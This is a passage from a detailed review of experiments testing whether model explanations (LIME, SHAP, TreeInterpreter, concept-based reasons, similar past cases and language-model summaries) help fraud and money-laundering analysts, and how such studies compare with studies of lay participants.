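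An analyst may also find a short list hard to use if it leaves out what she normally checks. Martin and colleagues gave the three analysts a spreadsheet of payment features and possible reasons for a decision, such as a suspicious address. For each reason, the analysts rated every feature from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important). The researchers averaged the ratings of the six features in each explanation. If several reasons applied to a payment, they used the one that gave the highest rating.

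| Explainer | Average rating, reasons to suspect fraud | Average rating, reasons to think a payment legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 2.21 (2.09–2.37) | 1.28 (1.26–1.29) |
| TreeSHAP | 2.15 (2.02–2.32) | 1.22 (1.20–1.23) |
| LIME | 2.05 (1.95–2.15) | 1.22 (1.21–1.23) |

For suspected fraud, the explainers ranked in the same order as in the test without payment details, but their intervals overlapped. Martin and colleagues think LIME may have done worse in both tests because it lists the same few features so often. All three explainers received low ratings for legitimate payments. The analysts explained that when nothing is wrong with a payment, all its features matter about equally. A six-line list suits that kind of judgment poorly, and most of the payments they review are legitimate.

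It is hard to say whether 2.2 out of 4 is a good match because the paper gives no baseline, such as the average rating of six randomly chosen features.

### Why a simulation can miss a useful explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation of this kind is worthless to an ideal decision-maker. Imagine someone who knows exactly how likely fraud is for every possible combination of payment details and score. The explainer calculates its list from those details and the score, so the list can't change that likelihood, and the best decision stays the same. If R is the best average result that someone can achieve with the information in brackets, then

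R(details, score, explanation) = R(details, score)

By the same argument, the score adds no information if the decision-maker already has every input that the fraud model uses. But the real analysts in the second experiment were faster and more accurate with the score. Information that is redundant in theory can still help people who have under a minute to review a payment.

A random forest trained on 1,000 payments isn't an ideal decision-maker, so an explanation could help it. The fraud model learned from far more payments, and its explanations pass on some of what it learned. This benefit should shrink as the simulation's training set grows, so the result of a SimEval depends partly on how much training data the researcher chooses. Nobody knows how many payments would correspond to a professional analyst's experience.

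The simulation also uses all the payment details at once, with no time or effort needed to read them. Suppose the headphones order has an odd card history far down the page. An explanation that lists this history could lead a hurried analyst to check it, but would add nothing to the simulation, which already uses it. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights give no information about whether a review is fake, so a SimEval would have rated them useless.

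Guo and colleagues criticize Chen and colleagues' measure for this reason. A general note that the fraud model is unreliable would be identical for every payment, so it couldn't help a simulation tell payments apart, but it could still help an analyst decide when to trust her own judgment. Guo and colleagues recommend recording people's decisions without an explanation first, then measuring how much information the explanation adds to those decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar idea to build a version of SHAP that shows how each feature affects the value of the information the model adds to a person's own judgment. Showing this version alongside ordinary SHAP improved people's decisions more than showing ordinary SHAP alone.

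Only an experiment with people could show whether the explanations improved the analysts' attention, and the second fraud experiment found no sign that they did.

### Language models as simulated users

Recent work replaces the specially trained model with a large language model that reads the explanation as text. *ConSim* (2025) scores explanations of text classifiers by how well they help a language model predict the classifier's output. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated this procedure and found that the language models could largely do the task without the explanations. The classifier had mislabelled half the test texts, so always giving the correct label would match its output 50% of the time. On several data sets, the language models matched it more than 70% of the time without seeing any examples or explanations. Adding explanations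 changed few of their answers.

*ConSim* can also hide the names of the categories, so that the language model has to rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues then tried an "explanation" that only named the predicted category. It beat all the real methods because it revealed which category each hidden label stood for. They tested fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may behave differently.

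The fraud simulation could also predict fraud from the payment and the score without using the explanations. Running it with the second experiment's lists of random or irrelevant features would have been a useful check. If it had done as well with those lists as with TreeInterpreter's explanations, its results could hardly have come from the contents of the real explanations.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, are more optimistic. They replaced the participants in five earlier studies with 14 language models that can read images, and compared only how people and models ranked the explanations. In a study of 70 healthcare professionals, the rankings from 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of the correlations were clearly above zero. Kenny and colleagues point out that a simulation is guaranteed to rank two explanations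 in the same order as people did only if its errors for the two differ by less than the human results do.

The fraud simulation does not meet this condition for TreeInterpreter. Its PDR was 2.9 points below the analysts' with TreeInterpreter and 0.5 points above theirs with no explanation, so its error differed by 3.4 points between the two arms. The analysts' PDR was only 0.8 points higher with TreeInterpreter than with no explanation, while the simulation's was lower.

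## What the analysts reported and how far they relied on the model

Neither fraud experiment measured reliance directly, because each analyst made only one decision per payment and the score came without a recommendation. The analysts' decisions, ratings and interviews show that they didn't follow the score mechanically, but not how much it influenced them. The explanations made the analysts feel more confident in their decisions, but the decisions did not measurably improve.

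### How decisions changed when the score appeared

In the 2024 experiment, analysts approved 71.7% of payments with the data alone and 80.8% with the score (p = 0.0008). Declines fell by 5.4 percentage points and escalations by 3.7.

This response to a risk score is slightly odd, because every payment in the review band scores too high for automatic approval. An analyst who read the score as a warning would have declined more payments, not fewer. Perhaps the analysts knew from experience that 520 is a low score for the payments they review.

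The extra approvals went mostly to honest customers. Good use of the score could explain this, but so could practice. In 2021, approvals rose only from 75% to 77% when the score appeared, and the analysts got worse at telling fraudulent orders from honest ones.

Jesus and colleagues blamed the 2021 drop in accuracy on the model's uncertainty. This explanation assumes that the analysts relied on the model's score, since a weak score can mislead only people who use it. But if all three analysts had followed the score, they should have agreed with one another more often than before. They agreed less often, although the comparison covers very few shared payments.

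### How well the score predicted the analysts' decisions

Martin and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how closely the analysts' decisions in the 2024 explanation arms tracked the score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen payment an analyst declined as fraudulent has a higher score than a randomly chosen payment she approved as legitimate. It is 0.5 if the score and the decisions are unrelated, and 1 if every declined payment scored higher than every approved one.

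Suppose an analyst declines payments scoring 540 and 590 and approves payments scoring 510, 530 and 560. That makes six pairs of one declined and one approved payment. The declined payment has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUC was 0.73 with TreeInterpreter and 0.70 with both LIME and TreeSHAP. In nearly three out of ten pairs of one declined and one approved payment, the declined payment had the lower score. The analysts were therefore not just declining every payment above a fixed score, which would have put the AUC at or near 1.

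An AUC of 0.7 doesn't mean that the score influenced the analysts. A new delivery address on a young account raises the model's score, but it would also worry an analyst who hadn't seen the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model and the analysts respond to the same signals, which would explain why the score made the analysts faster without saving the retailer much money.

The model's scores and the analysts' decisions would also agree to the extent that both identified fraud correctly. The published counts allow a rough estimate of this effect. About a third of the payments that the analysts declined were fraudulent, compared with 11% of those they approved. If the score had ranked every fraud above every legitimate payment, and the analysts had nothing else in common with the model, the AUC would have been about 0.62. The actual AUCs are higher, even though the score was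 far from perfect. The analysts and the model therefore probably made some of the same mistakes, such as flagging the same legitimate payments. This could be because the analysts assessed payments in ways similar to the model, or because they relied on its score.

Comparing the score arm with the data-only arm would help to separate the two possibilities. The model also scored the payments in the data-only arm, but the analysts couldn't see the scores. An AUC of 0.60 there and 0.72 in the score arm would suggest that seeing the score had changed decisions. If the AUC were about 0.7 in both, shared signals would be enough to explain it. Martin and colleagues published the AUC only for the three explainers, so it isn't available for either of these arms.

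### Ratings in the first experiment

In 2021, the analysts rated three statements after every payment that came with an explanation, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

- The explanation covered all the relevant information.
- It helped them decide faster.
- It was useful for making the decision.

Answers to the first statement didn't differ significantly between explainers (p = 0.24). The analysts rated LIME lower on speed than both SHAP and TreeInterpreter (p < 0.01 for each). Usefulness ratings differed overall among the three explainers (p < 0.01), but no pairwise difference was significant. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers.

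The analysts' speed ratings matched the measured times fairly well, because LIME was the slowest of the three explainers and TreeInterpreter the fastest. The ratings didn't match the other results. LIME's accuracy was between that of SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and the analysts agreed with one another most often when they had LIME's explanations.

Jesus and colleagues report many neutral answers and almost no extreme ones. The analysts apparently found the explanations neither very helpful nor much of a nuisance. The researchers asked these questions only about explanations, so the ratings allow a comparison between explainers but don't show whether the analysts preferred an explanation to none.

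### Ratings in the second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues fixed this by asking the same two questions in every arm. The first was "How confident are you in your classification?", with answers from 1 ("Not confident") to 5 ("I'm sure"). The second was "Did you have enough information to make a decision?", from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Absolutely"). The table shows how often analysts chose "I'm sure" and how often they rated the information 4 or 5.

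| Arm | "I'm sure" | Information rated 4 or 5 | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Score | 24% | 54% | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| TreeSHAP | 27% | 64% | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| LIME | 36% | 68% | 83.2% | 38.7% |

When the score appeared, confidence doubled, accuracy rose and analysts escalated less. Here the ratings and the results moved in the same direction.

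When the explanations appeared, analysts' confidence rose again, significantly so with TreeInterpreter (p < 0.001) and LIME (p < 0.0001), but their accuracy stayed about the same and they escalated no less often. Recall fell, though perhaps by chance.

The published paper reports that "I'm sure" answers rose by more than 10 points. The figures in the longer preprint show a rise that large only for LIME (12 points), compared with 9 points for TreeInterpreter and 3 for TreeSHAP.

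The preprint also reports that analysts declined fewer payments with TreeSHAP and LIME than with the score alone (p = 0.03), although both versions of the paper conclude that decision rates didn't change significantly. An ordinary test on the published percentages gives p = 0.03 for LIME but about 0.15 for TreeSHAP. So the analysts may have become both more confident and more lenient, at least with LIME.

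LIME's high ratings in 2024 are surprising because it was the analysts' least favorite explainer in 2021. In 2024 the analysts were asked how sure they felt rather than whether the explanation helped, and they had also had more time to get used to the explanations. Their confidence rose across the five arms in the order the paper lists them. If the analysts worked through the arms in that order, some of the increase may come from growing familiarity with the task.

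Familiarity can't fully explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell again in the two placebo arms, which came last. When the screen showed random or irrelevant features, confidence returned to about its level in the score arm. The analysts' ratings of the information fell much further, to below even their level in the data-only arm.

Those low ratings make little sense if the analysts took the question literally, because they had the same kind of payment data and the same model's score as in the score arm, and adding a useless list took none of that away. They seem to have rated the quality of the display instead. If so, the high ratings for the real explanations may also reflect approval of the display, and they are poor evidence that the analysts learned anything from it.

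Amarasinghe and colleagues were surprised that analysts with the placebos didn't escalate more. They conclude that the analysts could recognize a bad explanation but couldn't use that to improve their results. A simpler reading is that an analyst who ignores a bad list still has the data and the score, so the list gives her no reason to send the payment to a senior colleague.

The average ratings also don't show whether the analysts' confidence was justified, that is, whether decisions marked "I'm sure" were right much more often than the rest. The researchers recorded a rating for each decision, so they could check this, but they report only averages for each arm. They also don't report each analyst's ratings, and a single analyst who started choosing "I'm sure" for an extra 36% of her payments could have produced LIME's whole 12-point rise.

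Confidence ratings are nevertheless common in this field. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included a subjective measure, most often confidence. They warn that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

### What the analysts said in interviews

After the second experiment, the researchers talked informally with each analyst. All three said they had reviewed the payments as they would for a client, trying to be both fast and correct. They had used the explanations in quite different ways:

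- One used them as pointers to parts of the data worth a closer look. How carefully this analyst read them depended on whether they kept making sense in light of past experience.
- Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and got through payments much faster that way.
- The last read them carefully and double-checked them, but expected to get faster after coming to trust them.

The average effect of an explanation in this experiment therefore covers analysts with three different habits, and a team with more checkers or more skippers might get a different result. The papers don't link the interviews to each analyst's times, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from the analyst who checked everything. That analyst probably didn't account for all of the slowdown, because even the fastest analyst's times followed the same pattern across the arms.

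Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the experiment itself encouraged checking. At least some analysts went out of their way to confirm the feature values in the explanations, which they might not have had time to do at work. One analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than real reviewing because they had far fewer payments to review in the time available. Under normal pressure, the slowdown might shrink and the analysts might rely on the score more than they did in the experiment. The researchers recommend that future instructions remind analysts to treat the payments like any others.

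This kind of checking is also of limited use. An analyst can confirm that a delivery address is new, but not that it should have raised the score as much as it did.

Dropping explanations that don't make sense seems reasonable, and it protects an analyst from meaningless ones like the placebos. But the explanations that remain are the ones that match what she already believes, and those are the least likely to change a wrong decision. An analyst who judges a score by its explanation may also trust a wrong score with a plausible explanation or dismiss a correct score with a strange one.

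The analysts also said that managers at work often tell them what to aim for. These goals vary with the client and the season. On Black Friday, for instance, analysts may have to work at a different speed. How much an analyst should rely on a score depends on these goals, since a quick decision based mostly on the score may be good enough on a busy day. The experiment gave no such guidance, so each analyst may have set her own goals.

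### How to test reliance directly

A direct test would use the usual two-step design, in which the analyst decides once before seeing the model's advice and once after. The informative cases are those where her first decision conflicts with the advice.

Researchers commonly summarize these cases with two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept advice that would correct them, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they resist advice that would mislead them:

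RAIR = wrong first decisions changed to follow correct advice / all wrong first decisions followed by correct advice

RSR = correct first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all correct first decisions followed by wrong advice

Someone who relied on the model perfectly would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR, while someone who always followed it would score 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR. Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in 10 of their 22 experiments and RSR in 9.

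*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows why both measures are needed. Its 46 lay participants diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing a model's advice. The researchers chose 30 correct and 30 wrong predictions from each of two models. With a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, the average RAIR was 0.55 and the average RSR was 0.58. With a model trained mostly on dengue cases, RSR was higher, at 0.75, but RAIR was only 0.12. Participants were better at resisting the second model's bad advice but much worse at accepting its good advice. A single count of how often they switched would have combined these two effects.

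In fraud review, the experimenters could use the costs from the second experiment to turn the score into advice. They would advise declining any payment whose score implies a chance of fraud above the break-even point of about 21%.

This creates a problem for RAIR and RSR. Suppose 30% of payments with a certain score turn out to be fraudulent. Declining them is good advice, but 70% of those customers are honest, and the measure would count it as over-reliance each time an analyst switched to "decline" for one of them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and comparing her results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It then distinguishes between losses caused by following the model too often or too rarely and losses caused by failing to recognize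 when its advice is worth following.

Sample size would be another problem. An arm of a study might have 500 payments at the real fraud rate, first decisions as accurate as those in the 2024 data-only arm, and advice that catches 55% of the frauds and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate payments, as the simulated analysts did. If the analysts and the model erred independently, about 93 payments would count towards RAIR and 52 towards RSR. With two arms of this size, an explanation would have to change RSR by about 24 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 10% significance level. The real counts would probably be lower, because the analysts and the model seem to make some of the same mistakes.

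Researchers could include extra payments on which the model was wrong, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* did. But the analysts would then see the model make mistakes unusually often, much as they saw an unusual amount of fraud in 2021, and they might trust it less than they do at work.

Asking analysts for a decision before they see the score also adds a step to each review, and those who have already committed to an answer may weigh the score differently from those who see it at the start. Fraud researchers still tend to collect one decision per payment. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts marked each case as "risk" or "no risk" with the score and explanation already on the screen, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Some of them used a test system built into real review pipelines.

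A less disruptive test would still have analysts make one decision per payment, but would hide the score on a random half of the payments. If analysts rely on the score, their decisions should follow it more closely when they can see it. This would measure the score's average influence, though it wouldn't show which individual decisions the score had changed.

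## Explanations designed around fraud analysts' own reasoning

After the second fraud experiment, the three analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues what would make explanations more useful. They wanted to check explanations against the rest of the payment data and their team's usual reasons for a decision. They also wanted to know how accurate explanations had been on earlier payments. One analyst asked for all the important details in one window, to avoid scrolling.

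Researchers have built displays that meet some of these requests, including two built before the interviews. But the main tests measured the quality of the explanations or the analysts' opinions of them, not whether analysts decided more accurately or faster.

### Reasons that analysts recognize

*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes JOEL, a neural network that predicts fraud together with reasons such as "suspicious items" or "good customer history". This approach is called concept-based explanation. The researchers, most of whom were at Feedzai, drew up the list of reasons with help from fraud analysts. It includes reasons to approve a payment as well as reasons to suspect fraud.

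JOEL handles a payment in three steps:

1. Ordinary network layers process the payment data.
2. A "semantic layer" estimates how strongly each reason applies.
3. A decision layer uses the output of the semantic layer to predict fraud.

Training reduces the sum of two errors, one for the fraud prediction and one for the reasons, so the network has to learn both. For the headphones order, it might give "suspicious billing shipping" as a reason, so the analyst knows to check the addresses. She then marks the reasons behind her own decision, and the network learns from them.

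Nobody had labeled millions of payments with reasons, so the researchers used the retailer's existing fraud rules to create rough labels. They drew up about 300 links between rules and reasons, which let them label 9.3 million payments. For example, if a rule flagged a customer for trying several cards in a week, the payment got the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Three in-house fraud experts then reviewed 1,561 payments and labeled the reasons by hand. The researchers used 1,000 of these payments to train the network and 561 to test it.

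The AUC measured how well the network recognized each reason. The average AUC was 0.84 on the labels from the rules but only 0.54 on the experts' labels, barely better than guessing. Teaching raised it to 0.61.

| Reason | AUC before teaching | AUC after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.46 | 0.36 |
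| All details match | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.43 | 0.33 |

"Suspicious items" alone accounts for more than half of the net gain across the 12 reasons in the paper. Four reasons got worse, and all three reasons to approve a payment ended below 0.5, so an analyst who saw "good customer history" would have had little cause to believe it. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the experts understood some reasons differently, and suggest learning only from labels on which several experts agree. The rules were also a poor starting point for the approval reasons, because few rules describe honest customers.

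Analysts can check a feature more easily than a reason. They can confirm that an account is 1,100 days old, but "good customer history" is another prediction, which may be wrong even when the fraud score is right. Balayan and colleagues also acknowledge that a network can produce familiar reasons without using their meaning to predict fraud.

JOEL would replace the fraud model, and the retailer in the first fraud experiment didn't allow that. *ConceptDistil* (2022) instead keeps the existing model and trains a second one to predict the reasons and to approximate the fraud score as a weighted sum of them. As with LIME, the explanation is only as good as the approximation. *DiConStruct* (2024) adds a diagram of how the reasons affect one another. To find how much "suspicious device" matters, for example, the method sets it to absent and then to present and measures how much the prediction changes.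 The published results on a merchant's fraud data cover predictive performance, the accuracy of the reasons and how closely the explanations match the original model.

None of these measures shows whether analysts make better decisions. The three experts in Balayan and colleagues' study supplied labels but did not review payments with JOEL's explanations on screen, and the researchers left studying the effect on users to future work.

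### Similar alerts from the past

A bank can also show an analyst how similar alerts turned out. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, developed a display for this with the Dutch bank Rabobank. It finds the most similar past cases with known outcomes and plots them as points around the new alert. Points that are closer together represent more similar cases, and each point's color shows whether the case was fraudulent. If most of the nearby points were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new alert.

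The result depends on what counts as similar. Payments of $9,990 and $10,010 look almost identical, but a model that tests whether the amount exceeds $10,000 may treat them very differently. Weerts and colleagues therefore also compared cases by their SHAP contributions. The distance between cases a and b is

d(a, b) = √ Σⱼ (φₐⱼ − φ_bⱼ)²

where φₐⱼ is the contribution of feature j in case a. Two cases are close if the same features pushed their scores in the same direction by similar amounts. The plot then shows how often cases with a similar explanation were fraudulent, which is close to the record of past accuracy that the analysts asked for.

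To test the idea without people, the researchers assumed that a user's confidence that an alert is fraudulent equals the share of frauds among the retrieved cases, with each case weighted by the inverse of its distance, 1/d. Suppose the plot shows a fraud at distance 1 and legitimate payments at distances 2 and 4. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the user's confidence is 1/1.75, or 57%. If the user ignored the distances, their confidence would be 33%.

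Weerts and colleagues compared how well the simulated user's confidence and the model's own score ranked alerts, using fraud data from a Dutch bank and three public data sets on other subjects. On the fraud data, the simulated user's confidence mostly ranked alerts better than the model's score, provided the plot included at least about 20 past cases. It also did better on two of the public data sets but usually worse on the third. Comparing cases by SHAP contributions worked best on three of the four data sets, including the fraud data.

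So an analyst can learn something from past outcomes that isn't in the score. But the simulated user is just a formula, and a bank could use it to adjust the score without showing anyone a plot. Part of its advantage may have come from extra data, because the past cases included some that the model had not trained on.

Real users might also read too much into a plot of 20 cases. Suppose a payment and its neighbors each have a 15% chance of being fraudulent, the average in the review band. By luck alone, five or more of the 20 would be frauds about one time in six. That would make the risk look like at least 25%, above the 21% break-even point for declining.

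Four Rabobank fraud analysts tried the display and rated it 5.6 out of 7 for usefulness and about 6 out of 7 for ease of use. The researchers didn't measure their accuracy or speed. The dashboard also included the model's confidence and a SHAP chart, so the ratings don't show how much the plot itself contributed. Based on the analysts' comments, Weerts and colleagues expect it to help most when an analyst doesn't yet have a strong intuition about a case.

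### Summaries written by language models

More recent systems use a large language model to turn the evidence into text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe one at the Singapore bank OCBC, where they work. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. A model scores each customer, TreeSHAP finds the ten features that contributed most to the score, and a language model describes them as a set of red flags. The language model has to list the features behind each red flag so that an analyst can look them up.

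Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. They confirmed 89% of its 302 alerts as mules, compared with 61% of the 211 alerts a month from the bank's old rules. Confirmed mules rose from roughly 130 a month to 270, but the new system also chose alerts differently. Without a group of alerts that had the new score and no summary, the increase doesn't show whether the summaries helped. The analysts also read the summaries before confirming the alerts, so a persuasive summary could have raised the confirmation rate even if it was wrong.

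Zhang and colleagues tested the summaries separately on 20 alerts. Evaluators who didn't know which of three language models had written a summary rated it from 1 to 5. Summaries from the model the bank chose averaged 4.2 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. The most common errors across the three models included overstating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading ratios of incoming to outgoing money.

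All 20 alerts involved confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show how the summaries describe innocent customers. A list of red flags could easily make an innocent customer look guilty. The analysts said the summaries took less mental effort than the SHAP charts they had used before and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. The researchers don't report how long reviews took or how many errors the analysts made with either display.

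*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a format for money-laundering alerts that would reduce the risk of one-sided summaries. The language model must cite its sources and list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence. The system also makes small, plausible changes to a case and checks whether the recommendation and reasons change coherently. This makes a summary easier to check, but it tests the language model's consistency, not the investigator's decisions.

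Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, claim a time saving of about 61% for a system that drafts suspicious activity reports, which US financial institutions file with the authorities. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the efficiency gain at 3.06 out of 5 on average, and the researchers converted this to a percentage without timing anyone. By the same method, the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. When the researchers had a language model write reports directly from case data, it invented details, and checking and correcting the drafts took up all the time saved. This is a reason to time the whole job, not just the drafting.

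A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled test of written summaries with fraud or money-laundering investigators. The 2026 test with fraud analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared versions of SHAP, not written summaries.

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviews 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three had any human or user-facing evidence. One evaluated 500 automated card-fraud investigations, another included a comparison with reviewers, and the third tested phishing warnings on 750 people. Gabani lists controlled results from reviewers among the missing evidence. Companies may have run tests but not published them because the details could help criminals.

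### How the tests compare with the fraud experiments

The table compares the second fraud experiment, in the first row, with the most detailed tests of four other designs.

| Design | Score-only arm | Placebo | Cost-weighted measure | Professional users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3, accuracy and time measured |
| Recognizable reasons (Balayan and colleagues) | No | No | No | 3, supplied labels only |
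| Similar past alerts (Weerts and colleagues) | Simulation only | No | No | 4, gave opinions |
| Alert summaries (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No | No | 3, gave opinions |
| Drafted reports (Naik and colleagues) | No | No | No | 6, gave ratings |

The lack of placebos matters especially for designs that resemble analysts' own reasoning, because a false but fluent summary, or a familiar reason attached to the wrong payment, would be much harder to spot than a list of random or irrelevant features. As with the feature lists, the fact that analysts like a display is weak evidence that it helps them.

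Some evidence from another field suggests that an aid designed for one task can help more than a score alone. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment in which participants did a simplified version of matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers. The researchers highlighted passages in each reviewer's profile that resembled the submission. Participants chose better with these highlights, which didn't explain the model, than with the model's score alone, while highlights from standard explanation methods made their choices worse. A fraud screen could similarly group conflicting details, such as a billing address in one country and an IP address in another. This would also reduce the scrolling that one of the analysts complained about.

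*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) shows how researchers could run a larger test. Its participants sorted suspicious emails in three groups:

- 52 saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 59 saw them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts, but didn't know this.
- 56 saw the same order along with each verdict, a brief rationale and the agent's record of accuracy.

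Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of a better order from the effect of seeing the agent's output. The people in the last group learned that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% when it called one harmless, much like the record the fraud analysts wanted. A fourth group with the verdict and the record but no rationale would have shown whether the rationale made a difference.

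## How the results compare with studies of lay participants

Most experiments on model explanations use students or online workers, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than fraud analysts. When a study compares an explanation with the model's prediction alone, the explanation usually adds little to accuracy, whether the participants are lay people or professionals. The published results give little support to the claim that explanations sway lay people while professionals ignore them, or to the claim that studies of lay people make explanations look more useful than they are.

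### Students checking alerts with SHAP

The closest comparison is *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) by Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, who also designed Rabobank's display of similar alerts. They tested whether SHAP helps people tell correct alerts from false alarms. They had uses such as fraud detection in mind, but their 159 participants were mostly students and none of the data concerned fraud. A limited search of preprints found no experiment in which crowdworkers reviewed payments for fraud, though one may exist.

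In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest with five features was right to predict that people in a census data set earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten predictions using each person's data and the model's confidence score, then judged each one again with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it.

A difference that small could mean that SHAP has no real effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which found that the effect was smaller than their chosen limit of 5 percentage points. Their test statistics imply a gain of about 1 point, with a 90% confidence interval from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3. The second fraud experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points, so the students' results are stronger evidence against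 a large benefit than the professionals' results. However, the students may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, and the test treats their answers as independent.

The second experiment was more like fraud review, because participants saw all the information at once. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, checked predictions about pupils' mathematics grades at two Portuguese schools. They saw SHAP explanations for some pupils and not for others. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.76), but this result is much less precise. For an explanation that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the 95% interval for the effect runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. The decision times didn't fit the planned statistical model, so the researchers drew no conclusion about speed.

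SHAP seemed to change the reasons participants gave. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a SHAP chart that gave absences a large contribution. The researchers found shifts like this for 5 of 14 pupils. They compared many terms across small groups, so some of the shifts may be due to chance. They found no case where SHAP made people overlook a feature that others had used.

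The undergraduates also described afterwards how they had decided. Apart from the data, they mentioned the confidence score most often. When a SHAP chart made sense, they took it as support for the prediction, and when it didn't, they typically adjusted the confidence score in their heads. The charts rarely changed their minds.

### Three older experiments with online workers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Each labeled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, with accuracy of 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law school questions. All assisted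 participants saw the AI's recommended answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as words that LIME highlighted in a review.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlights were added. Based on the published figures, the 90% interval for the highlights' effect runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of less than 1. Explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other two tasks either. Replacing LIME's highlights with passages that a person had chosen didn't help, nor did showing evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure.

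The averages hide opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, participants who saw the explanation did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to discount its advice. Unlike the fraud analysts, participants found out after every answer whether they had been right.

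An experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 102 online workers looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the advice and 74% with the advice and an explanation (p = 0.02).

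Only 19 people saw the advice without an explanation, and the test treats each of their answers as independent. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, comparing people's scores instead of single answers would give p = 0.13. But the researchers repeated the experiment with almost the same setup and report the same main results, so the results are less likely to be due to chance.

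The study also compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredients. Yet 63% of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients. In a separate experiment, 183 people only had to guess what the AI would decide, and most of them preferred the similar meals. A designer who relied on preferences could therefore choose a different explanation depending on which task participants were given.

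In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. The coefficients resemble feature attributions, because multiplying a coefficient by the number of bathrooms gives the amount the bathrooms add to the predicted price. But they show how the whole model works, while LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time.

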